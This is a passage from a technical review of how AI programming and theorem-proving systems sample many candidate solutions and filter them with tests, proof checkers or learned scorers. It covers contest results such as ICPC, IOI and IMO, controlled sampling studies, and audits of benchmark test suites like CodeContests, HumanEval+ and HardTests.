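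In OpenAI's system, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model decided which to submit. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system chose its submissions "with no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". OpenAI did not disclose how many programs the models wrote, so the system may still have relied on a lot of sampling and filtering. Ahmed El-Kishky, also of OpenAI, later confirmed that the models could compile and test their programs before submitting them.

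Google's entry, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems, including one that no university team solved. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) explains that several Gemini agents each propose a solution, run code and tests, and revise their work using everyone's attempts. Filtering is therefore part of how the agents develop their solutions. The article doesn't give the number of agents or the amount of computing used.

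The ICPC's judge checked the programs from both OpenAI's and Google's systems. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it submitted to the same local judge as the university teams, under the same five-hour limit. According to Lin and Cheng, the ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not examine the system or the model behind them. The number of problems solved is therefore better established than how the systems solved them.

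Open-weight models have since come close to these results with a single attempt per problem. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's single attempts solved an average of 69.6% of the ICPC 2025 problems, or a little over eight of the 12, and nine was enough for a gold medal. The problems had been public for months by then, so the 69.6% may also be too high.

An exhibition match in July 2026 suggests that the hardest problems still take repeated attempts. OpenAI's system solved all five algorithmic problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest in Japan that OpenAI sponsored. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that two of the problems were not solved by any of the 12 human finalists. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*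 (2026), the system failed several times on two problems in the first two hours, then solved one after about three hours and the other later. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev described the system as a model with a small harness for using more computing during the contest. It had typically solved every problem in earlier contests in under an hour.

The table compares the programming systems whose candidate numbers or selection methods are at least partly known.

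| System and contest | Candidates per problem | Method of choosing submissions | Limit or penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode 2, Codeforces | up to 1,000,000 | Example tests, clusters, learned scorer | 10 submissions | 43% of 77 problems |
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 10,000, possibly per subtask | Tests, clusters, learned scorer | 50 submissions | 213 of 600 points |
| o3, IOI 2024 | 1,024 | Most computation used | 50 submissions | 396 of 600 points |
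| GenCluster, IOI 2025 | 5,000 per subtask | Clusters, then a tournament judged by a model | 50 submissions | 447 of 600 points |
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | undisclosed | Choice by a reasoning model | 20 minutes per rejection | 12 of 12 problems |
| Gemini, ICPC 2025 | undisclosed | Agents' own tests and revisions | 20 minutes per rejection | 10 of 12 problems |
| Ultra-CC, IOI 2026 | up to 1,800 | Variety, judge's scores, generated inputs | 50 submissions | 535 of 600 points |

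### Olympiad mathematics with and without Lean

Leading mathematics systems both with and without an exact checker reached gold-medal level on the problems of IMO 2025. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, writes its proofs in Lean and combines a tree search like AlphaProof's with a separate process that reasons in ordinary language. Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model reached the same level entirely in ordinary language, and Willison notes that neither used any tools.

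A system can solve most IMO problems without running an exact checker during the contest, though it may still benefit from some kind of checking. Ju and colleagues describe a project in which models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 write a proof, look for errors in it and revise it. This solved five of the six problems, far more than the models solved without it. The filter here is a model's judgement, which can pass a wrong proof.

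The lack of an exact checker matters more when there are many candidates. Lean's kernel can check thousands of proofs overnight, and a system that has found no valid proof can report that it failed. Proofs in ordinary language need expert readers, who can mark six solutions but not 500 attempts at each problem. Ju and colleagues add that even experienced mathematicians sometimes misjudge such arguments.

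AlphaProof solved 56% of a set of older Putnam competition problems, using 500 TPU-days on each. Later Lean-based systems did much better on the 12 problems of the 2025 competition. Ju and colleagues, citing the developers' own reports, write that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. The comparison with AlphaProof is loose because the problems differ.

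The newer systems also use Lean differently. AlphaProof's harness runs Lean after every tactic, so the network doesn't choose when to check its work. ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 to call tools itself as part of its reasoning. Other recent provers write a whole proof and use Lean only to check the result. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that one of them, Goedel-Prover-V2, proves 88.1% of the test problems in miniF2F within 32 attempts. A proof still counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it, but 32 attempts is very few compared with the number of samples AlphaCode used.

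Kripner and Straka caution against concluding that step-by-step search is obsolete. A large language model can write Lean proofs with little extra work from its developers, whereas a search system needs special training data and a close connection to Lean. Their small open system, modeled on AlphaProof, proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems within 16 attempts, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. They consider it an open question whether search with small models can compete with large language models given the same computing power.

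*Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (Infostart, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two Chinese companies claimed perfect scores on that year's IMO problems, RedNote for its model dots-note-3.0 and Huawei for its Celia system. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks. RedNote, which runs the social network Xiaohongshu, said that its model worked without human help and that the olympiad's organisers graded its solutions. Both companies said their systems received the problems only after the students had finished. The scores and the account of the grading come from the companies, and a perfect score doesn't show how many proofs a system wrote or how it chose among them.

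### Whether the filter became unnecessary or moved

One explanation for these results is that the filter compensated for weak models. If a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, even a perfect filter can add at most ten percentage points. OpenAI's system was close to that level at ICPC 2025, though it may have selected among answers internally before submitting. GLM-5.2 earned most of the points needed for an IOI gold medal with one program per problem. Google's and OpenAI's IMO solutions went through no outside checker until people marked them. On this view, models now find most of their own mistakes while they reason, so a filter has few left to remove.

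The other explanation is that developers moved the filter into training and into the tools that models call. AlphaCode's developers ran tests on a million programs for each new problem. Developers of reasoning models instead test many programs during training, which helps the models with every later problem. Ficek and colleagues trained a smaller model, Nano-CC, partly in this way. At each step it wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems and earned a reward only for programs that passed all the tests. The version they kept had trained for 39 steps and written about 40,000 programs. The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 programs pass or all 16 fail, so it learns mostly from problems that it can solve only some of the time.

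Lean can supply rewards for individual tactics as well as whole proofs. In Kim and Yun (2026), *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, every tactic in a proof that Lean accepts gets full reward. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error get one score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get another. If the third of five tactics fails, the model can learn that the first two were valid. This training raised one model's solve rate on miniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2% with 64 attempts per problem, but made no real difference on ProofNet, a harder benchmark.

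Nano-CC gained far more from imitation than from training on test results. Learning from solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, raised its single-program score on IOI 2025 from 21.7% to 46.7%, while training on test results added only 1.8 points. However, exact checkers may have contributed to the stronger model's own training. Ultra-CC also learned by imitation, but it started from a version NVIDIA had already trained with rewards from automatic checks.

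For programming, the second explanation fits better. The developers of o3 and of both ICPC systems let their models run code, and NVIDIA's systems ran candidate programs outside the model. None of these developers reports how the same system would do without running any code before submitting. The IMO results without tools are better evidence for the first explanation, because they rule out an exact checker during the contest, though not during training.

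Problems that are hard for a given model still require heavy sampling. NVIDIA traded accuracy for speed at IOI 2026 to draw more candidate solutions, and OpenAI's system needed hours and several attempts for the hardest AtCoder problems. As models improve, harder problems replace the ones they now solve on the first attempt.

Contest scores alone don't show how much of the improvement comes from better models rather than from filtering. OpenAI's ICPC result would be strong evidence that filters are no longer needed if the system drew one program per problem, but it would show how well filtering works if the system drew thousands and tested them all. Contests also have too few problems to distinguish systems with close scores. A prover with an 85% chance of solving each Putnam problem would solve exactly 11 of 12 about 30% of the time and all 12 about 14% of the time, so Seed-Prover 1.5 may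 be as good as the two systems that beat it by one problem.

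## Controlled comparisons of perfect and imperfect selection

Contest results come from whole systems, so they can't show how much the model and the filter each contributed. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the model fixed and changing only the number of candidates or the way of choosing among them. Most later work builds on comparisons from two 2024 papers. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem and counted how often at least one was correct. Stroebl and colleagues kept drawing programs until one passed an ordinary set of tests, then ran it on stricter tests. The models in both papers are now far behind the best ones, so the differences between selection methods matter more than the solve rates.

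### Ten thousand samples with and without a checker

Brown and colleagues used five sets of problems. For three of them, a program can check each candidate solution. Lean checks proofs of 130 theorems from miniF2F, and tests check code for 140 problems from CodeContests and 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite. An issue is a bug report or feature request from a GitHub project that the model must resolve by editing the project's code. The other two sets are GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, which contains harder ones. The researchers could grade every sample for these two sets because they had the answers, but someone with a new problem would have no answer key.

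Coverage rose on all five sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system resolved 43%. Between one sample and 10,000, the small model Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% of the CodeContests problems to 7.1%, and the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% of the MATH problems to 57%. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen too little code in training.

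Sampling a cheap model several times sometimes resolved more issues for less money than one attempt by an expensive model. Five attempts per issue by DeepSeek's model resolved 29.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite and cost $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue by GPT-4o resolved 24.0% and cost $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 26.7% and cost $51. The comparison holds only if someone can tell which of the five attempts worked. Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests for that, but a developer with an open issue usually doesn't have tests for the fix yet.

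Three methods were used to choose answers to the word problems without the key: taking the most common answer, taking the answer rated highest by a reward model (a learned scorer), and taking a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. With 10,000 samples, the model had written a correct answer to 126 of the 128 problems, and the best method picked a correct answer for 53.

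Some of that coverage may come from lucky guesses, since 10,000 attempts will often include the right answer by chance when it is a small whole number. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found valid reasoning in 96 of them. This is good evidence that the model rarely gets easy problems right by luck, but weak evidence about Pythia-160M on MATH, where guessing is more likely.

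They also found a GSM8K problem with a wrong answer in the key. A man loses $5 on one horse race, wins $11 on the next and loses one and a half times that amount on the third. The key gives his average loss as $3 per race, but it is $3.50. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem it failed. The weaker 8B model sometimes did, so the benchmark credited it with solving a problem it had answered wrongly.

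Learned scorers have improved since then, but not on every task. Iyengar tested Weaver, a newer method that combines many scorers, on 100 answers per question from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, Weaver's highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than with a method that asked a model to judge each answer once (46% to 49%).

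Asking more judges doesn't reliably help either. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement therefore made almost no difference on MATH-500, although it added 4.8 points on GPQA with 64 candidates.

### Flaky tests and correct programs that fail

Brown and colleagues report that the tests they relied on were flaky for 34 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (11.3%), meaning that the same code could pass on one run and fail on the next. For 30 of these issues, even the official solution sometimes failed. In two others, the task involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, and some candidate programs didn't sort the elements, so they passed only when the order happened to be right.

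Flaky tests are more dangerous with heavy sampling because each additional wrong candidate could pass by luck. If a wrong edit passes on 5% of runs, at least one of 250 wrong edits will almost certainly pass. Brown and colleagues ran the flaky tests 11 times on each candidate and took the majority verdict. At the 5% rate, this would reduce the chance that any of the 250 wrong edits is accepted to about 0.1%. Majority voting wouldn't help against a wrong edit that passes by luck on most runs.

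The same thing can happen without sampling programs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a development pipeline selects for lucky passes if it reruns a failed check until it passes and doesn't record the attempts.

The flaw in CodeContests was false negatives, correct programs that its tests rejected. Brown and colleagues ran the tests on the human solutions that the dataset labels correct. Of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, 35 had at least one that failed. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs, but their tests accept only one, a fault also present in AlphaCode's validation set. For others, the dataset's creators made extra tests by altering existing inputs, and some altered inputs break the problem's rules. For example, if a problem specifies a positive number and the test supplies zero, correct programs may behave differently.

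More sampling can get around some of these faults, because a later candidate may happen to print the output the tests accept. But part of the measured coverage then depends on matching peculiarities of the tests that the problem statement doesn't specify.

### Resampling until a program passes

In the first experiment described above, the same tests selected and judged the programs, so the experiment could not detect false positives. Stroebl and colleagues instead filtered programs with the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, and judged them with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. They drew at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP, using models ranging from CodeGen and Vicuna-7B to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

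One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B also rounded each number down to a whole number, so it would turn 2.5 into 2. It passed the original tests, which used only whole numbers, but failed the stricter ones. Other false positives crashed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The less often a model wrote a correct program on its first attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This relationship was nearly linear across model families. For some models, even a program that passed the tests was less likely to be correct than GPT-4o's first attempt, so those models can't match GPT-4o's accuracy by resampling against these tests, however many programs they write.

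Iyengar tried to replicate this result and found that the tests pass a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs than of a weak model's. Both trends can hold at once. For example, if a weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong ones, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is correct 85% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs, only about 5% of its passing programs are wrong, because it writes far fewer wrong programs in the first place.

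Most of the effect came from a minority of tasks. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the link with model strength was stronger on these tasks. Stroebl and colleagues had already excluded tasks for which the stricter tests looked faulty, and counting those would have exaggerated the problem. In 28 MBPP tasks, for example, every program that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones, apparently because of a bug in how the harness compared large numbers.

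#### How many attempts to allow

Stroebl and colleagues then set the penalty for a wrong program that passed at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the reward for a correct one. They shuffled each model's 200 HumanEval programs 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every limit on the number of attempts.

With no penalty, more attempts never hurt. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. In many other cases it was below ten. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. These low limits come from the mix of easy and hard tasks, as in the two-group model.

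The best limit on attempts also depended on the model, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, so the best limit for those families was much higher when the penalty was small. The limit of fewer than ten attempts therefore applies to particular models, tests and penalties.

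### Tests written by a model

The filter in that experiment was a set of human-written tests. Stroebl and colleagues note that developers often have no such tests and would have to generate them, but leave open how this would affect the results. Several later systems use model-generated tests and submit the candidate that passes the most. They don't require a candidate to pass every test, because the model may get a test's expected output wrong.

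In the Backspace problem, typing s = "abc" can produce t = "a". If the model writes a test for this pair and correctly labels it YES, the test catches a program that wrongly requires s to end in t. If the model labels it NO, that program gains a point and the correct ones lose one. Clustering avoids this risk because it needs only inputs, but it can't identify which group's outputs are correct.

*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 programs per task and used model-written tests to choose among them. The table shows some of the results. "In the pool" means that at least one of the 64 programs was correct according to hidden tests.

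| Tasks | Model | First program | Chosen from 64 | In the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 78.0% | 82.1% | 94.5% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 83.7% | 85.8% | 90.5% |
| HumanEval+ | GPT-4o-mini | 83.2% | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65.6% | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 70.6% | 74.7% | 78.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.1% | 75.7% | 88.5% |
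| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 74.5% | 86.4% | 91.2% |

Selecting programs with the generated tests was better than taking the first program in every case, but the gains varied widely. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer programming problems, it closed 59% to 71% of the gap between the first program and perfect selection, depending on the model. On HumanEval+, it closed only 5% to 31%. One possible reason is that the remaining mistakes on HumanEval+ mostly involve unusual cases, and a model that misses a case in the program may also miss it in the tests.

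On LiveCodeBench, the 7B model with 64 candidates did slightly better than a single program from the 32B model. On HumanEval+ it did slightly worse, even though its candidates included a correct program for 94.5% of the tasks.

He and colleagues tested the idea of shared mistakes directly by adding a false hint to each task description without changing the task. In one task, the program had to find the even numbers in a list, and the hint suggested the list was sorted. The chosen program treated every number after the first even one as even. The model's tests included no list that would expose this error, and the method chose this program over a correct one in the same pool.

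With false hints, the 32B model's score on HumanEval+ after selection fell from 85.8% to 72.0%. The share of tasks where the pool contained a correct program but test-based selection returned a wrong one rose from 4.7% to 12.0%. When He and colleagues kept the same candidates and removed the hint only from the prompt for writing tests, wrong selections became less common with all three test writers they tried, so the hints had made the tests worse as well as the programs.

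For the 7B model with false hints, extra tests raised the score on HumanEval+ only from 77.0% to 78.0%, and extra candidates lowered it to 76.7%. A separate check of each program's robustness, designed not to rely on the hint, raised the score to 81.8%. The hints are artificial, but a model that misreads an ordinary problem statement could make the same mistake in both its programs and its tests.

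#### Reasoning models and current systems

Neither He and colleagues nor Iyengar tested reasoning models on code. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, including reasoning models, in *S\**. In their method, the model writes several programs and revises each one using the public example tests. The method then compares the surviving programs in pairs. For each pair, the model writes inputs on which the two programs might differ, the harness runs both, and the model uses the outputs to choose the better one.

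With this method, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 85.7% of LiveCodeBench, close to the 88.5% OpenAI's o1 scored at its highest effort setting, and GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, outscored o1-preview by 3.7 points. These figures reflect both revision and selection, so they don't isolate the effect of the generated inputs. A much stronger model can still lose many points at selection, as in NVIDIA's results with Ultra-CC on the IOI 2025 problems.

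Developers have also tried to improve the tests by changing which model writes them and what that model receives. In *Code-A1* (2026), a separate test-writing model receives only the problem, and the harness runs 16 candidates on 16 sets of tests. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), the test-writing model also receives a candidate, which may help it target likely bugs but could also lead it to repeat the candidate's misreading of the problem. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a small model trained to write tests improved the results of GPT models that wrote the programs.

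All these methods run every candidate on every test, so eight candidates and eight tests take 64 runs. A learned scorer such as the one in *CodeScaler* (2026) scores each candidate in one pass, without tests. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) compared selection methods using 18 candidates and no example tests. Its method, which groups programs by their behavior, performed about as well as or better than voting on model-written tests.

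Newer models still write tests that miss their own mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to simulate the movement of an elastic solid by dividing it into a mesh of small blocks. The model tested the program only on a cube lined up with the coordinate axes. The program passed, but it failed an outside test with a distorted mesh. GLM-5.2's program for the same task passed the model's own checks of general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, but failed all six outside tests. These examples come from an analysis of failures, so they don't show how often such tests miss a mistake.

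Model-written checkers can also reject everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined checkers that models had written for other models' tasks. In each of nine setups, between 87.9% and 96.0% of the wrongly rejected outputs came from checkers that rejected every output they received. A developer with one known correct output can detect such a checker at once. Without one, the developer can't tell whether the checker is broken or the model can't solve the problem.

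### A correct answer in the pool and a correct answer submitted

The two papers from 2024 mainly measure different things, though they are often read as arguing for and against heavy sampling. Brown and colleagues measure whether a correct candidate exists, while Stroebl and colleagues measure whether the candidate that passes an imperfect filter is correct. The table above contains both kinds of result for the same programs. With 64 programs per task from the 7B model, at least one was correct for 94.5% of the HumanEval+ tasks, and the chosen program was correct for 82.1%.

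Both groups also acknowledge each other's point. Brown and colleagues warn that extra coverage is useful only if a checker can find the rare correct samples, and Stroebl and colleagues say their limit does not apply to proof checkers. For a theorem in Lean, where every accepted proof is correct for the formal statement, the two measurements are the same.

The two papers differ on code. Brown and colleagues treat tests as automatic checkers that turn coverage directly into solved problems, which holds if the user can run the same tests that define success. Stroebl and colleagues assume the user has weaker tests, which is closer to ordinary programming, and find that the gain is then smaller and can become a loss.

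### From short functions to contests and repositories

False positives limit the accuracy of what a system submits, and the limit is lower on problems that the model rarely solves. Both conclusions follow from the arithmetic, so they should hold beyond HumanEval and MBPP. The measured rates and the best number of attempts are much less likely to carry over, because these benchmarks are easy for current models and their tasks are only a few lines long.

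For contest problems, drawing many samples can help even when the tests are weak. Iyengar chose among programs by three older models using only the example tests in CodeContests, which pass few of these models' wrong programs. The predicted solve rate rose from 2.9% with a budget equal to four samples per problem from an 8B model to 15.3% with a budget equal to 256. This experiment did not penalize wrong answers. Real contests do, but the penalty is usually much smaller than the reward for a correct answer, so a limit of five attempts would make little sense there.

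In software repositories, a single attempt involves many steps and can be expensive, flaky tests are common, and a wrong edit may break something that no test covers. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) adapted heavy sampling to this setting. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues, the system wrote many edits, each paired with a test. It kept the edits that passed the most tests and asked a model to choose among them. At least one edit was correct for 69.8% of the issues, so no selection method could have resolved more than that from the same pool.

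False negatives can be more harmful in repositories because developers can make fewer attempts. Iyengar used 22 attempts per issue by a 32B model and had another model estimate the probability that each edit was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting every edit resolved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting only edits with an estimate of at least 50% resolved 25.1%, because the filter discarded correct edits and there was no second attempt to replace them. The best policy was no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

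On still larger tasks, the checkers may be the main source of error. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which asked models to rebuild whole programs, reports 28 faults in its own checkers. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work, and the researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. Faults that accept incorrect work may be undercounted, because people investigate unexpected failures, whereas a false pass looks like success.

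## Audits of test suites

Finding false positives requires examining programs that the tests accepted. Li and colleagues, who developed AlphaCode, did this by hand in 2022. From each set of problems, they picked 50 that their 1B-parameter model had apparently solved. For each problem, they checked whether one program that had passed every test was correct and fast enough.

| Problem set | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
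|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, before repair | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

Before the repair, six of the 50 CodeContests programs were both correct and fast enough. In the final version, two were wrong and 21 were correct but too slow. With samples this small, the true share of wrong programs in the final version could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%.

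These percentages are the share of passing programs that are wrong, averaged over the problems the model appeared to solve. They do not measure *a*, the chance that a wrong program passes.

The share of solved problems for which an audit finds a wrong program rises with the number of samples, because more samples add problems to the solved list, and the ones added late are mostly problems for which the model rarely writes a correct program. In the imaginary benchmark with five groups of problems and tests that accept one in a thousand wrong programs, that share would be about 6% with ten programs per problem and about 50% with 10,000. The share is also higher when the problems are harder, because each program is less likely to be correct.

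Li and colleagues drew far fewer samples for APPS and HumanEval, and the problems in those sets are simpler, so the advantage of the final CodeContests tests is probably larger than it appears in the table. The audit can't be used to count the problems wrongly marked as solved, because a problem with one incorrect program that passed the tests may also have a correct one.

### Making new tests by mutation

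CodeContests had weak tests at first because Codeforces does not display tests longer than about 400 characters in full. DeepMind could therefore collect few of the large inputs that catch slow programs. To add tests, DeepMind mutated existing inputs by flipping bits in binary inputs, randomly raising or lowering integers, and swapping or changing characters in strings. It then ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected answer.

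A mutation of this kind can catch the wrong rule for Backspace that gives YES whenever s ends in t. The example test includes the pair s = "ababa" and t = "ba". Swapping the last two letters of s gives "abaab", which can still produce "ba" but no longer ends in it, so the wrong rule gives NO where correct programs give YES.

Test generation stopped after 10 CPU hours or 200 new tests per problem, and it produced fewer than 200 for 6.3% of problems. The developers also removed validation and test problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, because a program that always prints YES might pass them.

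None of these mutations makes an input much longer, so the Backspace program that tries every set of presses would still pass. This probably explains why so many slow programs still passed after the repair.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used mutation on a larger scale to build HumanEval+. They showed ChatGPT the reference solution for each task and asked it for difficult inputs. A program then altered these according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number, repeating part of a string or removing an item from a list. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs, and conditions such as "n must be positive" removed inputs that the task did not cover. This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.

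One HumanEval task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the elements and then turned them into a Python set, which does not keep their order. The program passed the original tests but failed a new one in which both lists were [6, 8, 1].

Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k on the stricter HumanEval tests was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. The ranking also changed, with two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, outscoring ChatGPT on the new tests but not on the original ones. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. This is a serious problem for the method because a faulty reference gives new tests the wrong expected outputs, so correct programs can fail and programs with the same mistake can pass.

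### Measuring both kinds of error on contest problems

Examining programs by hand is impractical for thousands of problems, so later audits used programs that an official judge had already marked correct or wrong. They measured a test suite's false negative rate, which is the share of correct programs it rejects, and its false positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs it accepts.

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked the tests in CodeContests against 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the tests rejected nearly all the wrong programs, but only because they rejected nearly every program, including at least 90% of the correct ones.

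Wang and colleagues describe two main faults in the tests. Some tests accept only one of several valid answers, and others use altered inputs that break the problem's rules. Brown and colleagues had found both faults on a smaller scale. Only 67.1% of the generated tests in CodeContests had valid inputs, even though 30 correct programs had agreed on the output of each test.

To build CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had one model write a program for each problem that generates inputs, including large and unusual ones. Another model wrote a validator that reports any rules an input breaks. The first model revised its generator until the inputs passed the validator. A third program judged the outputs, so that any valid answer could count.

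The smallest version of CodeContests+ has an average of 25 tests per problem, compared with 101 in CodeContests. Yet over 80% more of its problems had tests that accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. Validators can still fail to check a rule, and human problem setters sometimes make the same mistake. The 2007 ICPC World Finals, for example, included an incorrect test.

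#### Hard problems and inefficient programs

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of passing programs that are correct, as AlphaCode's developers had done, but separated the problems by difficulty. Its test suite, HardTests, includes inputs aimed at likely mistakes. For these, a model describes flawed solutions to a problem, then writes programs that generate inputs on which those solutions should fail.

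Tests with random inputs often fail to catch slow programs. Suppose the task is to add up the distances from every point in a tree to its root, and a program retraces the whole path for each point. A large random tree tends to be shallow, so the program finishes quickly. But if the tree is a single chain of 100,000 points, the program needs about five billion steps.

The table shows the share of passing programs that were correct. He, Choi and colleagues used ten model-written programs for each of 1,253 problems and ten human contestants' submissions to each of 800 Codeforces problems.

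| Author of the programs | Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 93% | 64% | 39% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 95% | 95% | 71% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 99% | 95% | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 99% | 97% | 94% | 82% |
| Human contestants | CodeContests | 94% | 87% | 73% | 57% |
| Human contestants | HardTests | 93% | 85% | 74% | 64% |

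The share falls as problems get harder, as the arithmetic predicts for authors who seldom write correct programs. Nearly nine in ten of the 7B model's programs that passed the CodeContests tests on the hardest problems were wrong. HardTests helps the models much more than it helps with human programs. He, Choi and colleagues attribute this to slow programs, which made up 30.0% of the models' failures but only 14.9% of the human ones. (They had to rebuild the CodeContests procedure for the AtCoder problems, about half of the 1,253, so the CodeContests results for models partly depend on their reconstruction.)

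#### More tests and targeted tests

A program has to pass every test, so adding a test can only make a suite reject more programs. These may be wrong programs or, if the test is faulty, correct ones. If each test had a 0.1% chance of failing a correct program, independently of the others, a suite of 100 tests would reject almost 10% of correct programs.

*CodeContests-O* (2026) found signs in CodeContests+ that adding tests can make a suite reject correct programs. Generating several times as many tests raised the share of wrong programs rejected to 89.35%, but the share of correct programs accepted did not stay high. For the paper's own suite, a model revised the tests after seeing how known correct and wrong programs performed on them. The revised suite rejected 90.89% of wrong programs and accepted 89.37% of correct ones. The revisions improved both rates, which is possible because the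 model removed bad tests as well as adding new ones.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automated the "hacks" that Codeforces contestants use against one another. Its agent reads a wrong program that has passed the existing tests and looks for an input that will break it. The agent can run the program on small inputs to test a suspicion, then write code to generate a larger attack. A validator has to accept the input, and a known correct solution has to handle it. Adding the successful attacks to CodeContests+ produced CodeContests++.

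The table shows the results for 2,000 problems, half of which need a special program to judge the answers.

| Suite | Valid inputs | Correct accepted, ordinary judging | Wrong rejected, ordinary judging | Correct accepted, special judging | Wrong rejected, special judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 99.0% | 76.3% | 84.7% | 77.7% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 98.3% | 79.3% | 86.6% | 75.4% |
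| TACO, with inputs written by a model | 81.8% | 96.5% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 96.0% | 85.7% | 96.6% | 84.0% |
| CodeContests++ | 100% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 96.1% |

In Shi and colleagues' measurement, CodeContests accepts 99% of correct programs because they first removed invalid inputs. This supports Wang and colleagues' diagnosis that invalid inputs caused many of the rejections of correct programs. Removing these inputs also lets a few more wrong programs pass, because they had failed only on invalid inputs.

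About 24% of wrong programs pass the CodeContests tests on ordinary problems in this table, whereas the hand audit found that 4% of passing programs were wrong. These percentages have different denominators. The hand audit also counted slow programs separately and examined programs written by a model instead of by contestants. It used validation problems, which have more than twice as many generated tests as the training problems.

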